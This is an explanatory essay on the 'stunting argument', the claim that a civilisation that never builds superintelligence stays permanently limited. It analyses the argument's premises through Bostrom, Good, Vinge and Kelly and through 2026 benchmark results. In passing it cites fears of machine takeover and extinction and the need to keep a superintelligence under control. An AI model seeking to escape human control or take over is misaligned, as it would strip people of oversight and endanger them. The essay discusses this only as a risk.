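# The stunting argument: would civilisation be permanently limited without superintelligence?

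## What the argument says and the ideas it relies on

The stunting argument is that if minds can be more intelligent than ours, then there are some technologies humans can't discover, and a civilisation that never builds superintelligence will never have them. Such a civilisation might last for millions of years and still develop far less than the laws of nature allow.

Reversing human ageing illustrates the argument. Suppose physics permits a treatment that returns an eighty-year-old body to its condition at thirty, but finding it requires understanding thousands of interacting processes in the body at once, which no person or research team ever manages. People without superintelligence would then still grow old and die in the year 300,000, however rich they had become and however hard they had worked on the problem. Nobody knows whether ageing is a problem of this kind. The argument could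 still hold if ageing turned out to be an ordinary medical problem, provided that other important technologies were impossible to develop without superintelligence.

The claim has no settled name, but versions of it appear in essays, interviews and academic papers, usually in a sentence or two within a discussion of something else. "Stunting" here has its ordinary meaning of growth that stops early.

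### Superintelligence and its three forms

A superintelligence is any system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence, along with book-learning. A program that beats every human chess player but can do nothing else falls far short of this definition. It is an example of narrow AI, a system that can exceed people at particular tasks but not in general.

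The definition doesn't specify what the system is made of. Artificial intelligence gets most of the attention, but Bostrom also discussed genetic selection, drugs that improve memory and concentration, and whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. A mind produced by any of these routes would also be a superintelligence if it far outperformed the best human minds across the board.

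In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises the division.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would do a century of thinking in less than four days, and the outside world would seem almost motionless to it. The reading-group post puts the speed of a digital mind's components at ten million times that of neurons, but the mind as a whole would not necessarily think that much faster.

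A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It improves by adding members or organising them better, and it does best on work that its members can split up and do in parallel. Plenty of work is hard to split. In the post's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person would.

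A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, though it need not be any faster than people at the work they can do. Bostrom compares the gap between such a mind and ours to the gap between humans and other animals. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a similar distinction between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach even one human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

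Vinge's dog is close to the heart of the stunting argument. Extra speed and extra numbers look, at first sight, like ways of getting sooner to places that people would have reached anyway. The suspicion that some discoveries are closed to us altogether comes mostly from the idea of quality, from the thought that we might stand to some problems as the dog stands to algebra. (Bostrom himself thought that each form could eventually build the others, so that they differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can bring about in the end.)

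### What a limited civilisation would fall short of

Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean the stage at which a civilisation's capabilities are close to the maximum feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. That level depends on everything that is feasible, including what nobody has thought of yet. As rough examples of what a civilisation might develop on the way to maturity, his 2009 essay mentions medical nanotechnology, advanced molecular manufacturing, the uploading of human minds and self-replicating probes that colonise space, all of which he took to be possible in theory.

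Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. It could happen through a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but the form that matters for the stunting argument is a plateau, in which progress levels off far below maturity and stays there. People on a plateau need not be poor or unhappy. They might have cured most infectious diseases, ended war and settled into a comfortable routine for the next million years. A civilisation that eventually reaches maturity is not on a plateau, even if it takes fifty thousand years to do what a superintelligence would do in fifty.

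The most important term in the discussion is "existential catastrophe", which covers both human extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. Under the second part of this definition, a plateau can qualify even if it kills nobody and nothing ever goes visibly wrong. Whether a given plateau does qualify depends on what one considers desirable, so the step from "humanity never reaches technological maturity" to "that is an existential catastrophe" is partly a value judgement. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests calling such threats "stagnation risks" instead, because most ethical views favour preventing extinction but differ widely on how bad stagnation would be.

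### Where the claim comes from

This line of thought goes back at least to I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For a small percentage more, they could build a baby Newton, which they would educate, teach about its own construction and ask to design a better machine. Good expected an explosion in science to follow. He thought medicine would advance dramatically from month to month, and machines would take over the hardest problems while human scientists played a lesser part.

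He also wrote that if there turned out to be a limit to what machines could do, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women. The suggestion is unpleasant, but it shows that he was pinning his hopes on better minds in general, with computers as the most likely way to get them. In a note at the end of the chapter, the editor was more doubtful. The editor thought that some problems might delay even a very good machine for a very long time, and that human scientists might have the advantage on a few of them because they could draw on experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

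Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), came three years later and began with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." By an ultraintelligent machine he meant one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than we are. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

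Good's opening sentence is related to the stunting argument but distinct from it, though it is often cited as if the two were the same. Good was writing in the middle of the Cold War. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who researched Good's life for a book on the dangers of AI, took him to mean that people faced so many tangled problems, including the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could save them. That is a worry about surviving the next few decades, whereas the stunting argument assumes that humanity survives and is about what it could never do afterwards. Good also came to doubt his own sentence. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat reports a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, then in his eighties, suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing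 a machine takeover.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge described something much closer to a plateau. His main forecast was that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, whether in computers, in networks, through close links between people and machines or by improving the brain biologically. Progress would then speed up beyond prediction, and things that people had expected in a million years, "if ever", would probably happen within the next century. But he also considered what the world would look like if none of this happened, either because critics of machine intelligence such as Roger Penrose and John Searle were right or because brains had vastly more computing power than researchers supposed. Hardware would then improve for a while but level off, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Vinge thought this would probably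 look like a golden age and would also be "an end of progress". He compared it with a future predicted by the biologist Gunther Stent, and pointed out that Stent himself had said transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn the prediction.

In Vinge's golden age, people never create superhuman minds because they are unable to. He argued that if such minds were possible at all, competition between states and companies would lead somebody to build them. Later versions of the claim also cover a civilisation that could build superintelligence but never does, because of law, custom or fear of the consequences.

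Bostrom wrote in a 2009 essay that every invention, theory and philosophical idea we have has had to pass through "the birth canal of the human intellect", the image that best explains why anyone would expect a limit. He also called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. A rate-limiting factor only slows development, whereas the stunting argument needs the stronger claim that some things can never pass through the human intellect at all. Bostrom doesn't go that far in the 2009 essay. He had come closer in *Transhumanist Values* (2003), at least about ways of living. According to the summary on his website, wonderful ways of being may lie in a "posthuman realm" that we cannot reach as we are, but could reach if we enhanced ourselves with technology.

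The claim has been made explicitly since about 2015. Bostrom told IBTimes UK that year that reaching the best possible future requires creating machine intelligence at some point, and that it would be "a great tragedy" if nobody ever developed it. "Machine intelligence" is a looser term than "superintelligence", and the newspaper took him to mean human-level AI, though he mentioned an intelligence explosion a moment later. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a 2022 essay that superintelligent AI is necessary but not sufficient for an excellent future. In a 2025 interview Bostrom went further than he had in 2015, saying that never developing superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe.

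### "Never" and "not yet"

Soares is about as opposed to rushing toward superintelligence as anyone in the field, although these statements, read on their own, might suggest that he and Bostrom are in a hurry. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he argued for an international ban on AI research toward superintelligence. He was there to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI's *The Problem* reports that the institute's research scientists currently believe smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if people develop it this decade.

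Soares can consistently hold that we need superintelligence eventually and that building it with present methods would kill us. The stunting argument compares a future in which people build superintelligence at some time with one in which they never do. A ban that lasted two centuries and then gave way to a careful, successful project would not cause the permanent limit the argument describes, but a ban that nobody could ever lift would.

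Vinge had the same mixture of hope and alarm. He listed physical human extinction among the possible results and added that it might not be the scariest. In the interview where he spoke of a great tragedy, Bostrom also said he wanted the safety problem solved before anybody worked out how to build the AI. He has since become somewhat more supportive of speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) often favours moving quickly, but it argues from the lives of people who exist now and doesn't appeal to discoveries that humans could never make.

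### Where opponents disagree

Some opponents expect that human minds, with enough time and good enough instruments, could achieve anything that any mind could. Others accept that human thinking has limits but believe we could overcome them without superintelligence, through narrow AI, better tools and larger or better-organised research communities. Still others would accept that a civilisation without superintelligence is permanently limited but deny that this is a great loss, either because they care mainly about people alive today or because they consider a long, safe and comfortable plateau good enough.

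## Writing the argument out so that it can be tested

The opponents described above reject different parts of the stunting argument, and it is hard to tell which part while the whole argument sits in a single sentence. Written out in steps, it looks like this:

1. Some possible minds greatly exceed human intelligence.
2. Some valuable technologies are physically possible, but people could never develop them by their own efforts.
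3. A superintelligence would develop at least some of those technologies.
4. Nothing short of superintelligence would develop them, whether narrow AI, better instruments, moderately enhanced people or better-organised research.
5. If people fail to build superintelligence, the failure will last for good.

Therefore, civilisation would be permanently limited.

6. This limit would be a grave loss.

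The argument needs all of these premises, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each of the first five an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only about a 33 per cent chance.

The phrase "by their own efforts" in premise 2 rules out building a superintelligence and letting it do the work. *Superintelligence 5* distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can discover or do by itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can achieve by first building something else, including a better mind. If people can build a superintelligence, everything it could discover is within their indirect reach. Premise 2 is therefore about direct reach, and premise 4 adds that no tool or institution short of superintelligence would help enough.

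Premise 5 matters when someone uses the argument against an actual decision that people might later reverse, such as a ban on AI research. It adds nothing to the bare claim that a civilisation that *never* builds superintelligence is limited forever, because "never" already implies permanence.

### A faster mind may only arrive sooner

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Smarter minds could be possible even if there is nothing that only they can discover. Suppose that reversing ageing takes 5,000 years of thinking at human speed, with each step depending on the one before. A mind running ten thousand times faster would finish in six months. Human scientists, passing the work down from one generation to the next, would finish around the year 7000. The faster mind is vastly superior, and a great many people would die waiting for the human scientists to finish, but both would find the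 treatment. For a civilisation that lasts a million years, the delay would take up half of one per cent of its history.

A quality superintelligence seems to support the argument better, since by definition it does intellectual work that people can't do in practice. But premise 2 is true only if people can't reach the technology by any route, and some routes may not require that kind of work. For example, a superintelligence might design a drug from a theory too complicated for any human to follow, while people might find the same drug by testing two million compounds.

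Researchers can also accept premise 1 for purposes unrelated to closed-off discoveries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "no human ceiling", meaning that AI capabilities will not stop advancing once they match those of the most capable people. This is a sensible assumption for planning safety research, but it leaves open whether people could eventually make the same discoveries as the AI.

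### Wording that changes the verdict

Some versions of the argument are about AI and others are about superintelligence of any kind. If biologists bred or engineered people who far outperformed today's best minds in every field, and those people reversed ageing, this would refute the claim that we need AI but would fit the claim that we need superintelligence. The broader claim is easier to defend, but it has less bearing on AI policy, because a civilisation that banned AI forever could still get superintelligence some other way.

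It also matters whether the claim is that people could never discover a technology, never understand it or never use it. Farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and a patient can take a pill that no doctor could explain. Showing that a theory is too hard for us would therefore not show that we must go without the technology. The stunting argument is about discovery, in the broad sense of obtaining the technology by any means.

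Finally, "humans can't discover it" can mean that the discovery is out of reach in principle, out of reach in practice or only delayed. Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference. A civilisation that lasts a million years and always has ten million researchers would do ten trillion researcher-years of work.

| Work the discovery requires | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion researcher-years | People finish in 10,000 years | Only delayed |
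| 1,000 trillion researcher-years | People would need 100 million years, and they have one million | Out of reach in practice |
| No amount of human work is enough | People never finish | Out of reach in principle |

The verdict in the middle row depends on how long the civilisation lasts. If it survived for a billion years, the same discovery would only be delayed. If a discovery is out of reach in principle, people will never make it however long they last, but this kind of limit is by far the hardest to establish. Claims that a superintelligence would cure a disease "in a decade instead of a century" are about delay, so they do not support premise 2.

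### The version that is true by definition

One version of the argument is true but almost trivial. If superintelligence is feasible, it is one of the capabilities that make up technological maturity, and a major one, so a civilisation without it falls short of maturity by definition.

This has no bearing on ageing, space travel or anything else people might want a superintelligence for. The civilisation could have every other technology that physics allows and still count as immature. To test more than the trivial version, one can list everything a mature civilisation would have, cross out superintelligence, and ask what people without it would still lack. The stunting argument is interesting only if they would lack something valuable that remains on the list.

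The two ideas are easy to confuse because writers often describe them together. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would give life meaning if humanity developed superintelligence safely and used the "near magical technological powers" it can unlock. This describes one way to reach maturity, without arguing that it is the only one. Someone might also think that superintelligent minds are valuable in themselves, so lacking them would be a loss even if people had everything else. That judgement about value belongs under premise 6.

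### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which is in strong tension with premise 2. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, where "possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. It is about capabilities rather than particular inventions, so it might cover the ability to cross an ocean in a day but not any specific design of aircraft.

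The reasoning behind it is that funding decisions affect which capabilities arrive first much more than which ones arrive at all. If a government neglects some line of research, people may obtain the capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may eventually make the neglected route easy enough to need very little effort. Bostrom compares this to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where you pour determines where the piles build up first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. Premise 2 implies that some capabilities would never arrive, however long research continued.

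Others have stated the idea more strongly. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, extends it to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. A single useless capability that nobody ever developed would refute this version but not Bostrom's. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, assumes that people will realise any technology physics doesn't prohibit, given sufficient resources. This is close to unfalsifiable, because one can always blame a missing technology on insufficient resources. Takahashi also points out that technologies depend on one another, and that there would have been no telephone without the microphone. The stunting argument likewise claims that some technologies depend on superintelligence.

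Bostrom did not think his conjecture was true by definition, and he described two ways it could be false. First, some technology might be too difficult to develop, even with indefinitely long effort. This is premise 2 in its strongest form, applied to the whole civilisation and all its tools. Second, an important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. If premises 2 to 4 are true, a civilisation that permanently outlawed superintelligence while pursuing all other science would be an example.

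Suppose instead that the conjecture is true, and that the technologies in premise 2 provide important basic capabilities. Then:

- If research continues, humanity will obtain those capabilities.
- By premises 2 to 4, humanity can obtain them only by building superintelligence.
- So if research continues, humanity will build superintelligence.

The conjecture is compatible with the first four premises but makes a permanent limit much harder to bring about. Anyone who accepts it along with those premises has to expect superintelligence eventually, unless research effectively ends. The conjecture leads to the same expectation more directly if superintelligence is itself an important basic capability, which it surely is.

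Bostrom's best support for the conjecture is his discussion of plateaus in the same paper. He argues that if a technology is hard only because it takes many difficult steps, and each step is feasible, people will complete it given enough time. He asks sceptics whether they doubt that the technology is ultimately feasible or only that it will arrive soon. To stop progress permanently, the difficulty would have to be one that people can't break into steps. His example is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, which engineers can neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. He adds that the barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, because any one of them could transform the human condition.

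This last point is weaker against the stunting argument than it looks. Bostrom's list of routes includes artificial intelligence, and the stunting argument is about what happens if people never take that route to its end. His plateau also levels off before technology has fundamentally altered the human condition, and technology can do that well short of technological maturity. A civilisation could escape his plateau by greatly extending human life, then advance no further.

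The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that stories about superintelligence assume technology advances inevitably, and that this assumption constrains policy when policy should help decide the future of AI. The objection fits the step from "research continues" to "superintelligence arrives" better than it fits Bostrom's conjecture, which is conditional and doesn't predict whether or how people will use a capability. Societies can carry on with science and refuse one branch of it, and how long they could keep refusing is a political question that we can't answer with the picture of sand in a box. Fisher and Severini go further in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), arguing that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly subjective, philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, and not objective ones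 about the technologies themselves. The completion conjecture seems a fair example, because a few centuries of modern science are a small sample from which to judge what happens after a hundred thousand years.

Another kind of doubt is about physics. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why we see no signs of extraterrestrial civilisations, suggests that technology eventually runs into fundamental limits and that other civilisations may have fairly mundane technology. Such limits would weaken the stunting argument, because they apply to every mind, however intelligent, and so lower the level that counts as maturity. If that level is low enough, people could reach it without superintelligence.

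### An example from the EA Forum

*Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed*, a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum essay, is one of the few pieces that set out a version of the stunting argument at length. Longtermists hold that future people matter morally, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that we can influence how their lives go. The essay argues that longtermists should worry about a future without advanced AI as well as about AI that kills everyone.

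The essay is about "advanced AI", which is a broader category than superintelligence. The term covers systems that can at least plan, act as agents and understand their strategic situation, and a system could do all that without greatly exceeding the best people in every field. The author acknowledges the trivial version of the argument, that a strictly mature civilisation would by definition have solved artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across the board), but goes on to make the more substantial claim that "a future without advanced AI is one of perpetual technological stagnation".

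The author gives three reasons. The first is that AI could greatly accelerate scientific projects that would otherwise take millennia, which is a reason to expect delay without it, not stagnation. The second is that managing biotechnology, asteroids and ecological collapse may require prediction and coordination far beyond unassisted human capabilities. That would support premise 2 but not premise 4, because "unassisted" excludes narrow AI and every other tool. The third is that probes, terraforming and government across interstellar distances would almost certainly require autonomous, intelligent agents. That may be true, but the author doesn't explain why ordinary engineering couldn't produce good enough agents.

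Just before the conclusion, the author concedes that a good long-term future may not need all of this, and claims only that without AI the probability of such a future is "significantly reduced". The next sentence is "So much so that it's practically infeasible." The conclusion depends on this step from a lower probability to a negligible one, but the author gives no reason for it.

The slide makes a large difference to the numbers. In the essay, extinction has a value of zero, stagnation achieves perhaps a billionth of what was possible, and a successful future achieves, say, half of it. Suppose the chance of success falls significantly without advanced AI, from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. A future without AI would then achieve 10 per cent of what was possible on average, a hundred million times the essay's figure for stagnation. On these assumptions, the loss from giving up AI would come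 from a lower chance of success rather than from success becoming impossible, but it would still be about two-thirds as large as the loss from extinction.

The essay also assumes premise 5 without defending it. In the stagnation scenario, people are too afraid of AI to build it, live for another 100,000 years with welfare much like that of the 21st century, and then die in a volcanic eruption or asteroid impact. This requires the fear to last the whole time, and progress in medicine, energy and every other field to stop. Bostrom considered stasis near the current level the less plausible kind of plateau, because it would mean that humanity had reached its final condition during a period of exceptionally rapid change. He calculated that if growth continued at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be almost fifty times richer by 2100 than when he was writing. The stunting argument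 would be more plausible if it described a civilisation that grows for centuries without superintelligence and then stagnates.

### Three test cases

Premise 2 is easy to accept when it refers only to "some technologies", because readers don't have to picture any. Reversing ageing, self-replicating interstellar probes and molecular manufacturing are better tests, because the argument could fail in a different way for each. Bostrom listed technologies of this sort in 2009 and wrote that a superintelligence could develop them "quickly", which is compatible with people developing them slowly.

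**Reversing ageing** could let people live for about a thousand years on average, which is Bostrom's estimate for people who kept the low death rate of their twentieth year. (If the yearly risk of death is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so a risk of one in a thousand gives a thousand years.) Young bodies already exist, so a youthful body is clearly possible, but returning an old body to that state may not be. If researchers can repair the processes behind ageing one at a time and test each repair, people may only need more time. If a treatment works only when everything changes together, premise 2 looks stronger.

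**Self-replicating interstellar probes** would travel to a planet, build a manufacturing base there and launch more probes to other stars. Bostrom uses their common name, von Neumann probes, in a shorter chapter also called *The Future of Humanity*. If every probe launched two more, the thirty-seventh generation would have about 137 billion members, enough for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion. The engineering would be formidable, but much of it seems to divide into steps, such as propulsion, mining and repair. It is harder to say how much intelligence a probe would need on board to cope many light years from help, and whether narrow AI could supply it.

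**Molecular manufacturing** means building objects with atomic precision, using machines that guide molecules into place. It may not be possible. Researchers have used simulation and established physical laws to work out the properties of systems that nobody can build yet, an approach the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science. Bostrom reported in 2009 that this work had not produced a consensus on whether the technology is feasible. If it is impossible, a superintelligence couldn't build it either, and lacking it would not make a civilisation stunted.

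All three cases are biased against the stunting argument in one respect. People have already thought of them, so human minds have at least begun to understand them. If some discoveries are closed to us, the best examples may be ones nobody can name. Finding that people could manage all three would therefore weaken premise 2 without refuting it.

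## Is human intelligence the maximum?

The stunting argument requires both that there are discoveries people can't make and that some other possible mind could make them. Premise 1 supports the second requirement by claiming that some possible minds greatly exceed human intelligence. If people were already close to the best thinkers that physics allows, any technology we couldn't invent would also be beyond every other possible mind, and we would lose nothing by never building superintelligence. The usual reasons for accepting premise 1 come from computer hardware and from evolution.

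### Faster parts and bigger machines

According to Bostrom's figures in *Superintelligence 5*, a digital mind would have components about ten million times faster than neurons and could send signals between them about two million times faster. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through two billion cycles. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 120 metres a second, while signals sent as light would travel at 300 million.

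A digital mind also wouldn't have to fit inside a skull. If signals travelled two million times faster in a computer than in a brain, they could cross a computer 300 kilometres wide as quickly as a brain's signals cross 15 centimetres. A computer that size couldn't make full use of its fast components, because they would spend most of their time waiting for signals from one another. A digital mind's owners could also copy it, skills included, and easily edit the copies without harming the original.

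Most of this supports the possibility of greater speed and scale, which may only bring the same discoveries sooner. Speed also doesn't help without the right design. Two-gigahertz processors went on sale in 2001, but computers remained very poor at independent research for at least the next two decades.

Editing is the most promising item on the list for producing a better kind of mind. Researchers could alter a copy, test it, discard it if it got worse and try again thousands of times, which nobody could do with living brains. But this search only works if better minds are possible. The reading-group post says nobody knows how intelligent a biological or digital mind could be, but it still expresses confidence that digital minds could far exceed biological ones.

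### The least intelligent species that could do it

In his 2014 book, as quoted on organism.earth, Bostrom says humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks we filled that niche because we got there first.

The argument depends on timing. Our ancestors' brains grew over millions of years, but farming, writing and science all appeared within roughly the last 12,000 years, or fewer than 500 generations. That is very little time for natural selection to make people much cleverer. So people probably started a civilisation soon after they became able to, when they were only slightly more intelligent than the minimum it required.

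The argument's weak point is its assumption that civilisation began soon after humans became intelligent enough to start one. *Homo sapiens* lived for roughly 300,000 years before anyone farmed. If they lacked only a stable climate or a dense enough population, they may have been well above the minimum intelligence for most of that time. And even if Bostrom is right about the minimum, the maximum that physics permits could be only slightly higher.

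That would be a strange coincidence, though. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals leave descendants, and large brains need a lot of food, make birth more dangerous and lengthen childhood. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and our ancestors had to hunt or gather the food to supply it. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. There is no reason why the best brain a hunter-gatherer could feed should also be the best thinker anyone could build.

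Differences between people also suggest that human intelligence is not the maximum. A few mathematicians have been far better than nearly all their colleagues, with brains of much the same size and design, and it would be odd if the best of them had reached the maximum. Still, the evolutionary argument shows only that there was no reason for evolution to stop at a maximum.

### Kevin Kelly's objections

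Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks it is a mistake to compare minds this way. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless idea. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but it is unintelligent in most other ways.

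Kelly is right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but the stunting argument doesn't need one. It would be silly to ask whether a bicycle is better than a submarine overall, but only the submarine can explore the sea floor. Similarly, the argument depends on whether some possible mind would be much better than people at research. Kelly expects new kinds of thinking that we can use to "solve problems our intelligence alone cannot".

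Kelly also denies that any mind can be good at everything. He thinks human intelligence is a specialised product of our evolution, and that minds, like machines, have to give up some abilities to gain others. He points out that, after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. If the same is true of thinking, nothing will ever greatly exceed the best people in virtually all intellectual domains, and premise 1 is false as worded.

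This is a more serious objection, but trade-offs matter less when there are more resources to share out. A lorry is faster than a horse and also carries more. A superintelligence could also be a large collection of specialised programs, rather than the single mind Kelly imagines, with each problem going to whichever program handles it best. Kelly accepts that machines *as a class* outdo people physically, and a collection of programs could outdo us intellectually in the same way.

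Claiming only "better at research" instead of "better at everything" makes premise 4 easier to challenge. If a system could be superb at research and mediocre at everything else, narrow AI might be enough to make the missing discoveries, which would refute the premise. The two claims may differ little, because research across every field draws on most human intellectual abilities. But Kelly's proposal that people invent new kinds of thinking and combine them with their own might make superintelligence unnecessary.

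Finally, Kelly sees no evidence that intelligence can increase without limit. He says that other physical quantities are finite as far as we know, so intelligence probably is too, and he asks why we couldn't already be at or near the maximum. Premise 1 is compatible with a limit, provided that it is far above us, in the way that the speed of light is about thirty million times the speed of a sprinter.

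Kelly's question about where the limit lies is a fair one, and nobody can answer it directly. But for humans to be at the maximum, the best design for thinking would have to be one that evolved in a primate on 20 watts, and no improvement in its speed, size or organisation could make much difference. That seems very unlikely. Premise 1 is probably the safest premise in the stunting argument. (Kelly's remaining complaint, that thinking can't replace experiments, is about premise 3.)

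### How current AI compares with people

Building a mind much more intelligent than ours would show that human intelligence is not the maximum. Nobody had clearly done so by late 2026, but AI had matched people on at least one test that had been far beyond it in March.

That test is ARC-AGI-3, which its designers also tested on people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules, including what counts as winning. To score a level, the designers divide the number of moves in the human baseline by the number the AI needed, then square the result. An AI that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 therefore scores 1 per cent. The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level, and someone who matched it on every level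 would score 100 per cent.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and this one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. If Astra had completed every level with equal efficiency, it would have used about 26 per cent more moves than the human baseline to get that score. More likely, it failed to finish some levels and did well on the rest, because ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

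The same model scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In one run with this adapter, the model needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". In these games, remembering earlier work seems to matter more than thinking hard about each move.

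OpenAI had the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits Sol with solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how Sol did badly on the puzzle games until OpenAI changed how the model handled memory. We would expect this sort of unevenness if Kelly is right.

Scores have risen further since. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These figures may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7 per cent, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from either harness. ARC Prize didn't claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence, partly because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite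 goals.

AI has done worse at open-ended research, which is much less tidy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, having spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

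The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on one after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

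Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but all these models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But TecStudio, in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), relays complaints that the same model stops to ask odd questions and repeats steps on long tasks. Neither report is a good substitute for repeating the research experiment with newer models.

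These failures are not evidence against premise 1, which is about which minds are possible, not just which ones people had built by 2026. The standard was also high, since most people couldn't write an acceptable machine-learning paper in six days either.

### What a perfect score leaves open

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of possible discoveries. ARC Prize had ten people try each game and considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. This is what ARC Prize means by saying that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, although plenty of individuals got stuck. Needing half as many moves is a real advantage, but an AI that scores 100 per cent has still solved no game that people can't.

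Any exam marked against known answers has the same limitation. People had to find those answers first, so the exam can hardly include a question that is permanently beyond human ability.

An exam score could be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 possible discoveries, that people could eventually make 800 of them, and that examiners can set questions only about those 800. System A could make exactly those 800 and would score 100 per cent. System B could make only 700 of them and would score 87.5 per cent, but it could also make 50 discoveries that people never could. System A would score higher even though only System B could give a stunted civilisation anything it would never have found for itself.

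## Are any discoveries beyond people in principle?

The strongest reading of premise 2 is that some technologies are like the 50 discoveries that only System B could make. Humans could not find them with any amount of time or people, or with any tools short of superintelligence. Several philosophers have argued that human thought has limits of this kind, though they mostly had theories in mind rather than technologies.

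### McGinn, Chomsky and Fodor

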